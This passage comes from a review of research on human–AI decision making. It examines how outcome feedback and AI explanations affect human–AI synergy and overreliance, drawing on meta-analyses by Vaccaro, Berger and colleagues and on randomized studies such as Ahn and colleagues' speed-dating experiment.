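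Delay can also make the AI look better than it is, because a loan can default at any time before it is fully repaid. If 10 of the 70 bad loans default in the first six months, 690 of the 700 loans, or about 99%, are still in good standing then. By the time the others default, the officer may have forgotten the AI's advice about those applicants. The lender could store each explanation and show it again next to the outcome.

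Even when users see an outcome, it may not be the one they need to predict. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study learned immediately whether a defendant had been rearrested within three years, while a court would have had to wait to find out. The researchers note that rearrest is an imperfect and biased measure of whether someone reoffended. A user who learns from such outcomes may come to trust an AI because it predicts whom the police will arrest, even if it is worse at predicting who will reoffend.

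The lending example shows what an officer could learn, but real loan officers may behave differently. The experiments on limited feedback described here took place online or in laboratories, and none of them made people wait days for an outcome or hid the outcomes of cases they had turned down. We can therefore only infer from the arithmetic how much these conditions affect overreliance at work. A lender could check its own AI by approving a random sample of the applicants the AI recommends refusing. With 30 such loans, about 12 would be repaid and 18 would default, and the officer would see for the first time that about 40% of the AI's recommended refusals were wrong.

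## Pooled results from studies with and without feedback

Few experiments vary both explanations and feedback, so some researchers have compared whole studies instead. A meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, can show whether people did better with an AI in studies where they learned the outcomes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered the data for such an analysis in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, though they did not examine feedback themselves. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 comparisons.

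### Measuring what people and AI add to each other

The main measure was *human–AI synergy*, which is how much better or worse a person with an AI performs than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed it as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose buyers judge 70% of used-car prices correctly alone, the AI judges 80% correctly, and buyers with the AI's help get 77%. If the standard deviation of buyers' scores is 10 percentage points, synergy is (77 − 80) ÷ 10, or −0.3. The AI helped the buyers, but the AI alone would have done better. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

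Average synergy in the 370 comparisons was −0.23 (95% interval, −0.39 to −0.07). People did 0.64 better with an AI than without one, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Explanations made almost no difference, with average synergy of −0.25 when people saw them and −0.21 when they didn't.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. Synergy averaged 0.46 where people were better and −0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. On photographs of birds, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People who know a task well may also be better at deciding when to trust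 the AI.

### What the reanalysis found

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that average synergy is low partly because most experiments gave people little chance to learn. They went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants got outcome feedback during the main task. Only 10 papers had conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. Three of the 10 examined how people's use of the AI changed over trials. None varied whether participants got feedback.

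Other collections of studies show the same gap. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed experiments on AI-assisted decisions in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. According to Berger and colleagues, only 6 of the 124 studies gave outcome feedback, and Lai and colleagues did not discuss this.

The table shows Berger and colleagues' estimates of average synergy, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average.

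| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Feedback | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people saw explanations, synergy was about 0.60 higher in studies with feedback than in studies without it (0 to 0.94). The interval starts at exactly zero because the method averages over many models, including some in which feedback makes no difference. When people saw no explanations, average synergy with and without feedback differed by only about 0.12.

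For studies with explanations, Berger and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 21 for a difference between those with and without feedback. This means the data are 21 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 95% sure that there is a difference, and someone who gave it a 10% chance should now give it about 70%.

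In studies without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59. Someone who started out 50% confident that feedback matters should drop only slightly, to 37%. These data therefore provide no evidence that feedback matters for advice without explanations, but they don't show that it is useless either. According to the supplement, 48 of the comparisons with feedback and no explanations come from Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment with distorted images, so this part of the table depends heavily on one task.

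In the table, explanations were associated with synergy that was 0.17 lower in studies without feedback and 0.32 higher in studies with it. The difference of about 0.5 favors combining explanations with feedback, but Berger and colleagues analyzed studies with and without explanations separately and don't report a test of that difference.

### Do explanations help only when people can check the AI?

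Berger and colleagues infer that explanations raise synergy only when feedback lets people learn to verify the AI's reliability. They call their reanalysis "by no means definitive", and the caution is justified because the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from very few studies.

Their supplement marks five publications, covering seven tasks, as combining explanations and feedback. Bansal and colleagues used three of the tasks, which involved beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions. Alufaisan and colleagues had people predict reoffending. In the other three tasks, people labeled pictures, classified images of leaves or classified images of livers. Only the publication on labeling pictures examined change over trials.

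These publications supply 24 comparisons, while another 148 have explanations but no feedback. It is hard to tell how many of the 24 come from each publication because the supplement's table doesn't match the text. The table lists 11 publications with feedback and 137 comparisons, while the text gives 10 and 98. The total of 172 comparisons with explanations also differs from the 142 that Vaccaro and colleagues counted. These discrepancies may not change the direction of the result, but small differences in coding could matter when so few studies support an estimate.

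Results also varied greatly between comparisons. In the model for studies with explanations, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is larger than the 0.60 difference between studies with and without feedback. So a new experiment with both explanations and feedback could easily produce strongly negative synergy.

Studies with feedback may also differ from the others in ways that raise synergy. Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to leave room for the two to do better together. On the beer reviews, for example, people working alone classified 82% correctly and the AI classified 84%. They point out that in many earlier experiments the AI was far more accurate than people, so people could do little except make its answers worse. Bansal and colleagues found positive synergy on all three tasks, with and without explanations.

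Berger and colleagues checked for such differences by repeating the analysis with each of Vaccaro and colleagues' study characteristics added in turn, including whether people or the AI did better alone. The direction of the results stayed the same. But that comparison ignores the size of the AI's lead, so the beer reviews, where the AI led by 2 percentage points, count the same as the fake hotel reviews, where it led by 18. Adding characteristics one at a time also can't account for several that occur together, such as a close match in accuracy, clear answers and bonuses for good performance.

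Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues randomly assigned explanations among people who all got feedback, so their two publications provide a better test than the other three of whether explanations help when people get feedback. Neither team found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were 4 points more accurate than the AI with ordinary explanations and 5 points more accurate without them. Dividing these differences by the standard deviations among participants gives synergy of roughly 0.7 with explanations and 1.0 without. Synergy was high in both groups, so it didn't depend on the explanations.

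These results don't rule out a benefit from explanations in the three studies with images. Bansal and colleagues also showed participants the AI's confidence score both with and without explanations, so the explanations may have had less to add. But the results show how a pooled average can make synergy that comes from the choice of task look like an effect of explanations and feedback.

If people benefited mainly from learning how reliable the AI is, feedback should also have raised synergy for advice without explanations, since it shows how often the AI is right in both cases. The reanalysis found little sign of that, which counts against the proposed mechanism. This result would make more sense if people learned which explanations accompany errors, or if outcomes and explanations together taught them the task. Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments provide some support for the second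 possibility, since people in them learned much more from an outcome with a reason than from an outcome alone.

Berger and colleagues think their estimate may be too low, because most studies report an average over all trials, including early ones before people had learned anything. That is reasonable if feedback caused the difference, but it doesn't help show whether it did. They also looked at three studies with data for each trial, and found that participants learned to align with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals. Aligning with a better AI usually raises accuracy, but people who follow it more often may also accept more of its errors.

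### Higher synergy with more overreliance

Feedback could make explanations more useful without making people accept wrong advice less often. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, people working alone are right in 70%, and each case has two possible answers. The figures below are invented.

| | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 70% | 50% | 66% |
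| Explanations, feedback | 95% | 60% | 84% |

Without feedback, people score 14 points below the AI alone, and with feedback they score 4 points above it. Synergy therefore becomes positive even though overreliance rises from 50% to 60%. People gain far more by accepting right advice than they lose by accepting wrong advice, because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong.

In the pooled studies, overreliance could easily increase even when synergy was positive. The AI was better than people in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and in such cases people can often raise their accuracy just by following the AI more. With the beer reviews, for example, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations even though synergy was positive.

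Overreliance can also rise while accuracy stays level, so a meta-analysis of accuracy can miss it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model did not improve people's average accuracy, but people relied more on the AI's predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more.

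To test whether feedback reduces overreliance, a meta-analysis would have to pool how often people accepted right and wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues collected average performance, and Berger and colleagues used the same data. Researchers could calculate acceptance rates from each participant's decisions, but Berger and colleagues note that few datasets with those decisions are public.

### Newer meta-analyses

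The average finding also holds for newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and screen experiments with generative AI and extract their data. The system adds new papers as they appear, and by October 2026 it had covered 420, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Average synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), based on the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone.

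Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002), which the 2024 meta-analysis had not found. This doesn't show that people used the AI more selectively, since they could also have improved by following a better AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because studies with explanations may differ in other ways, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. They report no analysis of outcome feedback, so the newer studies neither support nor contradict the findings of Berger and colleagues.

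*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) pooled experiments on classification tasks. People did better with an AI that gave explanations than without help, but the explanations were not the main reason. The apparent effect of explanations also varied with a study's risk of bias, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing studies.

### Pooled and randomized evidence

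Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both explanations and feedback in their speed-dating study and found no significant interaction between the two in either weight of advice or prediction error, whereas the pooled studies suggest a large one. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Someone who learned to follow good explanations more and bad ones less could have much higher synergy with the same average weight of advice.

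That can't account for the result on prediction error, which does measure performance. In Ahn and colleagues' first experiment, the 95% interval for the interaction between feedback and global explanations ran from −0.125 to 0.166 standard deviations, where a negative number means less error. The pooled studies showed a swing in Hedges' g of about 0.5 towards better performance. These results are closer than they look because they use different standard deviations. Ahn and colleagues used the variation among single predictions, whereas Hedges' g uses the variation among people's averages, which is smaller because chance variation partly averages out over many trials. If a person's ten predictions were independent, their average would vary only about a third as much, and an improvement of 0.125 would become about 0.4. A swing of 0.5 would still fall slightly outside this experiment's interval,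 but the pooled estimate is uncertain enough to include much smaller values.

The tasks differed too. Ahn and colleagues chose a task the AI did better than people, because they saw little benefit in AI advice otherwise. Their participants could improve mainly by following the AI more, and feedback encouraged that with or without a chart. Bansal and colleagues' participants were about as accurate as the AI, so they could gain more by working out when to overrule it. Second dates are also harder to predict than whether a beer review is positive, and Berger and colleagues warn that feedback teaches people less when outcomes are noisy or useful clues are missing. Feedback and explanations might therefore work well together on some tasks but not on speed dating.

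The interaction in the pooled studies could just as well come from the choice of tasks, with feedback contributing little. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned feedback, so their results deserve more weight on the question of cause, though they come from a single task. The pooled studies cover more tasks, but none randomly assigned feedback, and in the two publications that randomized explanations among people who all had feedback, the explanations brought no clear benefit.

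Even a proven gain in synergy would not show whether feedback reduces overreliance. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot was right on the first four questions, so following it would have raised synergy on those questions. But feedback showing that it had been right also made people more likely to accept its false claim on the fifth.
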